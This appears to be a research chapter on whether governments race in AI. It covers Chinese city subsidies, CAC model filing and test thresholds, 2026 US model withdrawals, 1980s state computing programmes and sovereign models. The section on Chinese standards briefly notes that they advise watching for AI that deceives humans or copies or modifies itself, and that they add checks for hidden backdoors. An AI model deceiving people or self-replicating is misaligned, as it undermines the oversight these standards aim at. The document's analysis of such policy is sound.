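Chinese local governments have wide powers over their economies, and their leaders' careers depend partly on growth and on carrying out national priorities. A white paper from Japan's economy ministry, METI, describes competition between local governments as an important mechanism of China's development. When the central government names AI as a priority, local officials who back it can please Beijing and attract companies that they may otherwise lose to other cities.

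Fang, Li and Lu, in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to classify policy documents and found that local governments' compliance with central industrial policy rose from 2013. They said this could lead to overcapacity across whole industries. A separate study, summarised in VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

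In Pekingnology's *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity*, the economist Lan Xiaohuan argues that this produces haste as well as duplication. A local government may invest in an industry that does not suit its region because the investment is politically correct. Companies then build quickly, he says, because local leaders change often and the next one might cut the subsidies or give them to a competitor. Lan was writing about factories, but subsidies for AI models can disappear in the same way.

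Cities have set targets for how many models they want developed. Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) aimed for three to five foundation models, which are general-purpose models that serve as a base for others, and 100 models for particular industries by the end of 2025. Hangzhou Municipal Government's draft plan *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025) aimed for two world-class foundation models and at least 25 industry models. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for registering a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. A draft scheme from Shenzhen's Longgang district offered 2 million yuan for each of the first ten advanced industry models to pass national registration, which would have rewarded speed directly.

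These officials are in something close to a multipolar trap. The country might do better with fewer, stronger developers, but a city that stopped its funding would lose companies to its neighbours, whether or not anyone earned a return on the money.

### Hangzhou's subsidies

Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, set out its terms in *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), which run until the end of 2027. Three of them matter most to a developer:

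- Computing vouchers, worth 250 million yuan a year in total. A voucher covers up to 30% of a contract for Chinese-made computing power, or generally 20% for other hardware, with a normal limit of 8 million yuan per company per year.
- A single payment of up to 500,000 yuan for registering a model, tied to the cost of testing it.
- Awards of 200,000 to 1 million yuan for up to ten companies whose models do well in downloads and performance rankings and which contribute to the open-source community.

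Suppose a start-up spends 20 million yuan in a year on Chinese computing power, registers its first model and wins the largest award. The city could pay it 6 million yuan for the computing power, 500,000 for the registration and 1 million for the award, or 7.5 million in all. The company would still have to find the other 12.5 million, as well as its staff's wages. If every company claimed the maximum voucher, the annual budget would run out after 31 companies.

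Subsidies of this size can help a small developer decide to enter, but they can't cover the cost of competing at the frontier. The supercomputer that Liang's hedge fund bought in 2021 cost four times Hangzhou's annual voucher budget. Qian argues that the rewards are still large compared with the cost of some training runs. The start-up MiniMax spent about $535,000 renting computers to train its M1 model, and Xuhui's top reward is worth about $715,000. That comparison leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so it makes the subsidy look more generous than it is.

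Other cities made similar offers. At least 17 promised computing vouchers, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers 'Computing Vouchers' to Small AI Startups*. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, as Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024) reported.

### Five cities and one start-up

Cities also buy shares in developers through guidance funds, pools of public money that invest in favoured industries. In 2025 five of them put money into Zhipu, a start-up spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and now called Z.ai. Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, a copy of a Caixin article, gives the sums.

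| Month (2025) | City | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hangzhou | Part of a round of more than 1 billion yuan |
| March | Zhuhai | 500 million yuan |
| March | Chengdu | 300 million yuan |
| April | Beijing | 200 million yuan |
| July | Shanghai | 1 billion yuan |

Chengdu wanted Zhipu to create Sichuan province's first major AI model. Hangzhou already had DeepSeek and Alibaba but still backed their rival Zhipu. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* described Chinese cities as competing to support promising start-ups.

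In Zhipu's case, competition between cities concentrated money in one developer instead of creating five. The competition may still have multiplied models, since Chengdu was paying for one of its own. It also helped keep Zhipu in the contest by giving it more money to spend on matching its rivals.

### What did the state institutes want?

Some developers were nonprofits. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), was backed by the city and the science ministry. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which was a record at the time and ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had. The comparison favors Wu Dao 2.0, because it used only some of its parameters for any one word, while GPT-3 used all of them.

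BAAI had no investors, so it probably wanted a record for the prestige it would bring the institute and Chinese science, and for the public funding that prestige attracts. Two years later it released Aquila, a language model in Chinese and English, as open source, according to The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. That would be an odd choice for a developer trying to capture a market. Wu Dao 2.0 is good evidence that a state institute will compete with a foreign company for a record, but it does little to show that the institute was hasty or careless.

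Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has concentrated on computing. In 2021 it worked with Huawei to train a language model, PanGu-α, on Huawei's chips. *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer* (Luo and Chen, 2024) reports that the city's plan to become a leader in AI particularly emphasizes the laboratory's next supercomputer, Pengcheng Cloud Brain III. The laboratory seems to be trying to give China the ability to train large models without foreign hardware. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer to competing with companies, since it is one of the few public institutions that build general-purpose models.

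Qian concluded that state-affiliated developers mainly built infrastructure and filled niches that private companies had ignored, rather than competing for frontier capabilities. The institutes may have influenced the race more through their people. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, also co-founded Zhipu, which has investors.

### Xi's question

Complaints about duplication began early. When the science ministry's institute published its count of 79 models, the institute's head, Zhao Zhiyun, called for more planning and coordination of resources. In November 2023 Li said that companies "and even cities" were stocking up on chips to train their own models from scratch, which he called an enormous waste. Liang has also said that too many Chinese teams build foundation models. Li and Liang may be right, but both run developers that would gain from having fewer rivals.

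In July 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting on urban development that proposals for new projects always featured the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes the remark from the front page of the People's Daily.

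His question was part of a wider campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that it defeats its own purpose. Its firmest measures targeted car makers. According to Particle News' *Xi Jinping Orders Discipline in EV and AI Expansion to Tackle Overcapacity*, the cabinet promised to regulate price-cutting and make the companies pay suppliers within 60 days.

Local governments went on paying for AI. Within a fortnight of the People's Daily article, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) set out 1 billion yuan of vouchers for computing, models and data. Six months later Beijing was advertising that it had the most registered models. Neither city was necessarily defying Xi, who had questioned whether every province should develop AI, since both are obvious places for the industry.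 But analysts cited by Chinascope pointed out that the central government had itself encouraged the rush. Officials in less suitable provinces therefore had to weigh Xi's one question against years of encouragement.

China's central government could free its cities from their multipolar trap by making them all stop competing. Its reluctance to do so in AI suggests it feared falling behind the United States more than it disliked waste.

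### Who was left by late 2026?

Many developers gave up. *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？* (张, 2026) sorted the survivors into internet giants, specialist AI companies and firms that serve a single industry. By early 2025, the start-up 01.AI had turned to building business services, mainly on DeepSeek's models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and the video-generation business Kling was considering a listing in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). DeepSeek took on state investors but gave them little control.

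The price war affected the developers that stayed in the market. By 张's figures, the price of using Chinese models online had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, and Zhipu and MiniMax were still losing money. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported that in June 2026 developers were competing on price while building models with trillions of parameters. By August some were reportedly raising prices instead (Chen, 2026, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*). Zhipu roughly doubled its price in the first half of the year, and its usage still grew about fortyfold.

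Scarce computing power continued to hold developers back. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax launched its M4 model in December, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 out of 100, blamed a shortage of computing power and promised a stronger version soon. A company without close rivals might have waited for that version, though MiniMax may simply have wanted customers to start using the model.

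### Customers or subsidies?

The timing of the boom suggests that subsidies did not start it. Of the 79 models in the May 2023 count, 28 dated from 2022 and 19 from early 2023, according to figures reported by ThePrint, so the other 32 were older. Most therefore came before ChatGPT, and all came before the schemes that Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai announced in 2024 and 2025. The total tripled between June and October 2023. Local authorities were already offering some public computing power by then, but ChatGPT's success is a more likely cause of such a sudden jump.

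A later surge also followed a rival's success. Qian found that registrations of new models rose about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Since approval takes two to five months, this timing fits reports that developers hurried out new models to compete with R1. Subsidies may have affected where developers registered their models. The five provinces that account for more than 80% of the models offer generous rewards, but they also have the most money and talent.

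Public and private investment are harder to separate. Beraja, Peng and colleagues found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) that private funds tend to follow government ones. Among AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71% received government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Some of those firms might not have attracted private money without the state's approval. Even "private" funds contain public money. The state's share of the capital in funds that invest in yuan rose from 20% to 41% between 2014 and 2023, according to a venture capitalist cited in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*.

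The state is also a customer of AI developers. 张 found that the industry's largest source of revenue was installing models on clients' own servers, mainly for government bodies, state-owned companies and other large firms. This work brought in 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025. Developers that sell to ministries are responding to a market that the government did much to create.

Public money probably added many small models and helped some start-ups survive, while private companies supplied most of the competition among leading models. Osawa reported in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo have since begun building models from scratch. These companies are large enough to have little need for an 8-million-yuan voucher.

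## Can a government that wants to win also hold developers back?

While Chinese cities were paying companies to build more models, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, was making some of the same companies wait to release them. The CAC can keep a chatbot offline until it is satisfied with the answers. In 2026 the American government also delayed or withdrew leading models. Neither government has shareholders, but each wants its country to lead in AI. The question is how far a state will slow down its own companies when it fears a foreign rival.

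### Who has to file

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the final version was more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging to innovation than the draft.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to all typical public chatbots and image generators. Officials can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations.

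Guangzhou's official guide to filing describes the procedure:

1. The company gets a form from its provincial cyberspace office, assesses its own model and writes a report. It also hands over its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and two kinds of test account, one with its additional content controls and one without.
2. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company must change the documents or the model and submit again.
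3. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which carries out its own review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at this stage has to file again.

If an app only calls a model already on the register, its provider registers with the local office and does not need to submit a security assessment report.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in its first year. They described repeated rounds of testing before release. One said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. For those companies, the procedure has much the same effect as a licence. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms were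 much looser and let companies file up to ten working days after launch.

### What the tests cover

Companies assessed their models against a technical standard called TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) gives the text in English. The standard calls for three banks of test questions:

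- A general bank of at least 2,000 questions. The company samples at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The company samples at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. The company again samples at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

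With samples of 300 questions each, a model can answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 permitted ones and still pass. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

Of the 31 risks, 17 concern discrimination or breaches of "socialist core values", a category that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about an AI system escaping human control.

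Chapter 4 of the 2024 standard does advise companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the compulsory assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could meet all its requirements without testing for any of these dangers.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that the new standard kept the 31 risks and the sizes of the question banks. The website Tech Jacks Solutions lists the same refusal thresholds as before. The standard adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for AI that runs on a user's own device, but its main requirements and list of risks do not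 include the warning about deception, self-copying and weapons.

Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard. CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the standard's stricter provisions given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

Other changes in 2026 also had little to do with catastrophic risks. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. Its article on AI promises state support for research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, but it is too general to specify what developers must test. Merits & Tree's July newsletter lists new rules for chatbots that imitate human companions and a clean-up campaign that had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. The national planning agency was promising faster work on a comprehensive AI law, which could eventually introduce tests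 for severe risks.

### From months of waiting to a faster queue

Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later. Zhipu and the start-up Baichuan, among others, opened their chatbots at about the same time. The date, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, suggests that Baidu was waiting for approval. Baidu may also have needed some of that time to improve the product, so the regulator may not have caused the whole delay.

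The CAC let several companies launch together, which prevented any of them from gaining a long lead at home. They also faced little competition from ChatGPT in China. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked Chinese permits, according to a later note by Han Kun. A company loses much less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too, and Scott Alexander called this kind of restraint coordination.

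The regulator has since approved services much faster. The table combines official totals from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | Services added | Total at the end |
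|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

The average number of services registered each month with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rose from about 20 in 2024 to 50 in 2026. These figures exclude 955 apps that had registered by the easier route. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful applications, so we can't tell how many services it has kept offline.

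Waiting times have also fallen, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that personal guidance for companies had cut the average from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The quicker reviews may be just as careful, since guidance can help companies avoid mistakes in their applications. But competition with other cities also gives Beijing's officials a reason to make filing easy.

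The national regulator, the CAC, was under pressure too. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was struggling to keep up with filings. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs.

Foreign companies may have waited much longer. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. In November 2026 it completed a Chinese filing that added its tablets and laptops to the service, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The regulator may not have caused most of that delay. Under the 2024 standard, a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one already filed in China, so Apple could not simply reuse its American arrangements.

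### Slower releases, but not slower training

Much of what a frontier developer does falls outside the rules:

- **Research and internal use.** The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. In May 2024 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had been registered. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to release them.
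- **Services for business clients.** These face lower hurdles than consumer products, though Bit Wise heard that regulators sometimes treat them as public.
- **New versions.** Qian found that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The technical standards leave companies to reassess important updates themselves.
- **Services abroad.** A company can launch overseas while it waits for approval at home.
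- **Open-weight publication.** The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention putting a model's parameters online for others to download. Anyone who uses those parameters to run a public chatbot in China still has to file.

The exemption for new versions matters most for racing, because a developer whose chatbot is already on the register can usually release a new version in response to a rival's model without registering again. The filing rules are therefore unlikely to explain the long gap between DeepSeek's V3 and V4.

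Regulators also review a model only after its developer has built it, so the developer can work on the next one while it waits. Baidu upgraded Ernie Bot to a new model, Ernie 3.5, in June 2023, while most of the public was still waiting for access. A late launch can slow training indirectly, by postponing revenue and feedback from users. But the approval process could also make a company work faster, because if approval takes three months, a company that wants to launch in September has to finish its model by June.

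The Chinese government has given up some speed for political control. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes control of information as the government's top priority and says companies have lighter duties before release for other risks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* traces China's standards to leaders' worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. China's filing rules partly support Lovely's view that governments make sacrifices more readily than firms do, but the loss of speed was small and did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

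### How Washington held back three models

The United States had no comparable filing system when it began to intervene in 2026. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement.

The government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

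These delays were short, but they affected some of the world's most capable models. They show that a government trying to stay ahead of China can still interrupt the business of a company that has investors to satisfy and close competitors.

It is less clear that the government was putting safety before winning the race. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so a government could hold back a model to protect its lead. The public also knows little about how officials decide. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. China publishes its standards and successful filings, but it does not disclose exactly what its officials test either.

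The two governments also differ in which companies they restrict. China's rules apply to every company that wants to launch a public chatbot. The Commerce Department's action took two models from one company off the market, which gave its competitors a chance to win its customers. If developers expect restrictions to be selective, they have less reason to believe that their rivals will be held back too. A 30-day review for every frontier model would be fairer, but a voluntary framework cannot guarantee that every model gets one.

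Neither the Chinese filing rules nor these American measures required a developer to stop training. OpenAI voluntarily stopped its largest training run in August.

### Owning a developer and being able to stop it

Owning a developer is different from being able to stop it. Private investors own most of Anthropic, yet the Commerce Department took its best models off the market. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company but had no chance to delay ChatGPT. An outside regulator with a test account and the power to block a launch may be able to restrain a developer more than an owner who depends on the company's managers for information.

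State ownership does not remove the need for such a regulator. State laboratories and government agencies must also file their public chatbots, and they appear in the records collected in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. The government evidently did not assume that a public institute's chatbot would be safe just because the institute had no shareholders pressing for its release.

This distinction also affects how we should interpret a developer's speed. A profit-seeking company may launch late because a regulator requires it to, and a state institute may launch early because no one can stop it. Neither case would tell us much about whether profit causes racing unless we knew what the developer would have done without outside restraint.

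A regulator's power also stops at the border, so it cannot make foreign developers wait. The more a government fears those developers, the more harmful a delay at home will seem. China's shorter queues and America's preference for a voluntary framework are what we would expect from governments with this fear, although both would also suit companies that want to start earning money sooner.

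## What happened when governments raced in computing in the 1980s?

Governments were already worried about foreign progress in AI in the 1980s. In the autumn of 1981 Japan unveiled its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Within about three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had started large research programmes of their own. Politicians and officials, who had no shareholders to pay, ran most of these programmes.

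### Japan's plan

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided the growth of Japan's steel, car and electronics industries, sponsored the project. In 1982 MITI and several computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. The companies lent ICOT its first engineers and computer scientists, about 40 people all under 35, for three years at a time. The project had spent just under 57 billion yen (about $320 million) by the time follow-up work ended in 1994. Its yearly budget was less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development.

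ICOT based its computers on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and then asks it a question. The computer answers by searching for a proof, a chain of rules that leads from the facts to the answer. ICOT planned to speed up the search by dividing it among many processors that worked in parallel. It wanted a machine that could perform 100 million to 1 billion reasoning steps per second, at a time when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

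MITI wanted Japan to lead in computing. It also wanted to answer the accusation that Japan used foreign ideas without contributing any, much as Liang Wenfeng later wanted China to stop "freeriding". Japan planned to share the project's results with researchers abroad and invited Britain to take part. It probably would not have done either if it had expected the winner to take everything.

### Four responses

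| Programme | Who ran it | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | American companies | Opened in 1983 | About $300 million in its first eight years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research | 1983 to 1993 | $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computing budget |
| Alvey Programme | British government, with companies and universities | 1984 to 1990 | About £350 million, of which the government paid about £200 million |
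| ESPRIT | European Community, with companies and universities | 1984 to 1998 | About 1.5 billion European currency units in the first phase, half of it public money |

MCC was a private venture. William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, and 19 companies had joined by the time MCC opened. Members paid a joining fee of $150,000, which later rose to $1 million, and then funded the projects they wanted. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a project could license its patents. MCC therefore belongs with the commercial developers, although Congress helped it by relaxing antitrust law.

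Strategic Computing is the best documented of the government programmes. DARPA commissioned a history of it and then withdrew the funding, but the historians finished the book. They never got full access to DARPA's files, though they interviewed most of the main participants.

### The usefulness of Japan

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, came up with the idea for Strategic Computing. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and needed much more money (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). He suggested a new programme to Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, just as Japan was announcing its own.

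In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn used competition with Japan to justify the spending. He noted that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the foreign threat, because Cooper wanted clearer military uses, but the three main areas of research were the same. If the plan had been a response to Japan, it would probably have changed more when the rival changed.

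Competition from Japan was still the best argument to use in Congress. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the agencies that could respond. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating, but Congress was alarmed. In April 1983 a senior House Armed Services Committee staff member complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

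Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and were not very worried, because they thought the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper later admitted to the historians that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Officials rarely volunteer that they convinced Congress of a threat they did not believe in, so his account is probably credible, though he may have enjoyed looking shrewd in hindsight.

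Americans had good reasons to fear Japanese competition in general. Their firms had lost much of the market for televisions and memory chips, and Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was sincerely alarmed. But the Fifth Generation project itself was small (Strategic Computing alone ended up costing about three times as much), and it depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

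Accounts of Strategic Computing differ on how much Japan mattered. A common one is that Japan's Fifth Generation project shocked Washington into action, as Sputnik had. Many veterans of the programme say they were seizing a technical opportunity. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to promise specific applications. Roland and Shiman think concern about Japan did the most to persuade Congress, but they also give weight to Kahn's ideas, President Reagan's military build-up and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper.

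These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the people who funded the research from the people who did it. Members of Congress seem to have believed they were in a race. DARPA's leaders mostly did not, but they gladly accepted the funding.

### Did the governments race?

The governments often cited rivals when explaining their programmes, but Cooper's admission shows that such statements prove little. The timing of the announcements is better evidence. A British government mission attended Japan's Fifth Generation conference in October 1981, and the Alvey Programme was a direct reaction to Japan's efforts. Without them, Britain would probably have started later or spent less.

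The evidence on spending is mixed. Fear of Japan made Congress more generous in 1983, but cuts disrupted Strategic Computing after Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, while Reagan protected his missile-defence programme. If American leaders had thought Japan was about to win something irreplaceable, they would probably have protected Strategic Computing too.

None of the governments seems to have refused to pause on the grounds that others would not stop. Nobody offered a joint pause, and few people thought the research was dangerous enough to need one.

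The governments raced mostly by announcing and funding programmes. It is much harder to find a laboratory that changed its daily work in response to a foreign one.

### The vehicle that had to perform

Strategic Computing produced a great deal of haste, but most of it had little to do with Japan. Cooper believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products they could picture. The October 1983 plan therefore promised a computerised assistant for air force pilots, battle-management software for the navy and a self-driving vehicle for the army. *Computer technology*, a review of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the three products as intended to appeal to the different services.

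The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the showpiece. According to the plan, such a vehicle might travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. Clint Kelly, who ran the project, asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "added twenty percent". When they protested, he settled for a schedule they still thought was too hard.

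Roland and Shiman describe several ways in which the timetable then distorted the research:

- **The order of work.** DARPA chose the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle in August 1984, and later added an extra demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. MIT, which was supposed to develop some of the vision software, did not receive its contract until August 1985.
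- **The choice of methods.** Martin Marietta bought most of its parts ready-made, because it could not risk a public failure with experimental ones. One of its programs for following a road worked by assuming that the ground was flat.
- **Access for researchers.** Universities were supposed to test their ideas on the vehicle, but the company needed it for rehearsals. It ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the demonstration of June 1986.

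The vehicle passed its first test when it covered about a kilometre of road at roughly one metre per second, slower than most people walk. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic dustbins. The next day a panel came to review the project, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised it as "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April.

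Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own experimental van, which it did not have to demonstrate to the press. The van moved at ten centimetres per second in early tests. The university kept improving its vehicles after DARPA cancelled the army's, and a later one reached about 100 kilometres an hour on a motorway.

Kelly's deadlines hurried the work, but this was not racing in the sense used here. ICOT was not building a self-driving vehicle, so he could not have set the deadlines in response to one. He set them partly to push the researchers, and the public demonstrations also helped keep Congress and the armed forces interested. A state-backed developer may have no shareholders to impress, but having to ask for its budget every year can have a similar effect on its work.

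### Killer robots and care

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded by researchers who feared nuclear war, accused Strategic Computing of leading to "killer robots". Its members expected the scouting vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how it would recognise friendly soldiers or children. They also suspected that the programme was secretly part of Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and feared that an error in such a complex system could start a nuclear war.

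Their suspicion had some basis. The 1983 plan listed missile defence among the military tasks that needed automation, and Cooper had told senators that the two programmes were connected. When senators asked him whether a president would have time to approve a response to a Soviet launch, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. But Cooper privately doubted that missile defence would work, and he helped move it out of DARPA. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing was a cover for missile defence.

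There is little sign that governments sacrificed safety to win, even here, where we would expect to find it. The vehicle never carried weapons into battle, and the army showed little interest in it. One officer complained that it was too big, too slow and painted white. DARPA and the navy fed the battle-management software live data at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, but kept it isolated so that it could not accidentally affect real operations.

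The programme may have avoided harder choices only because the technology did not work well enough. A robot tank that could have fought in 1987 would have forced DARPA to decide how much testing was enough while competing with the Soviet Union. The critics' objections did not slow the programme, and according to Roland and Shiman they even improved its reputation in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of intelligent war machines.

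The engineers Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks raised a different objection when the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the programme in 1984. They doubted that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had promised, and Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. His objection fits what happened to the vehicle better than the fear of killer robots does.

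### How the programmes ended

ICOT built five parallel computers and helped develop a new branch of logic programming, but the machines failed commercially. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they could do the same work faster and more cheaply. Britain's programme ended in 1990. ESPRIT continued in new phases until 1998, and MCC's members voted to dissolve it in 2000.

Strategic Computing did not produce the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers gradually turned to building faster parallel computers for science, and DARPA let the programme lapse in June 1993 without an announcement. Meanwhile, the American lead over Japan in AI and software had grown. Roland and Shiman credit this partly to Strategic Computing and partly to other public programmes and companies such as Microsoft.

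In the 1980s, hardly anyone expected that the first country to build a reasoning computer would gain permanent control over the others. The loser would have bought the winner's machines and tried to catch up, as American chip makers were already doing. Enmity was therefore low, especially since Japan was an American ally. The governments now funding their own models have seen AI become far more capable, so the calm of the 1980s is a poor guide to how they will behave.

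The profit motive was also present in the 1980s, since many of the companies that governments were paying and protecting had shareholders. MITI wanted Japanese companies to sell more computers, and Congress wanted American companies to keep their customers. Kahn's draft of May 1983 reserved only 25% to 30% of the money for universities and most of the rest for industry. A decade later, congressional investigators found that DARPA had favoured two suppliers of parallel computers, Intel and Thinking Machines, which together held about two-thirds of the commercial market.

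## Do governments that pay for their own models race today?

In the 1980s governments paid for research into machines that might one day reason. Today a government can buy chips, hire a team and have a working language model within a year or two. People call such a model sovereign if the government pays for it so that its country or language does not depend on foreign suppliers. Governments may have any of three aims in paying for one:

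- To match the frontier. The model must come close to the world's best, so every foreign release raises the standard and gives the government a reason to hurry.
- To serve a language or the public sector. The model must write good Maltese or know the terms that officials use. A new model from OpenAI does not make it any worse at this.
- To avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. The country wants a model that nobody abroad can withdraw, as the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026. An old model may be good enough to translate documents but not to defend power stations against hackers, so a government that starts with this aim may end up trying to match the frontier.

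### Falcon's climb up the rankings

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is the clearest case of a state institute seeking a high rank. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes it as the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, so it answers to the government rather than to shareholders.

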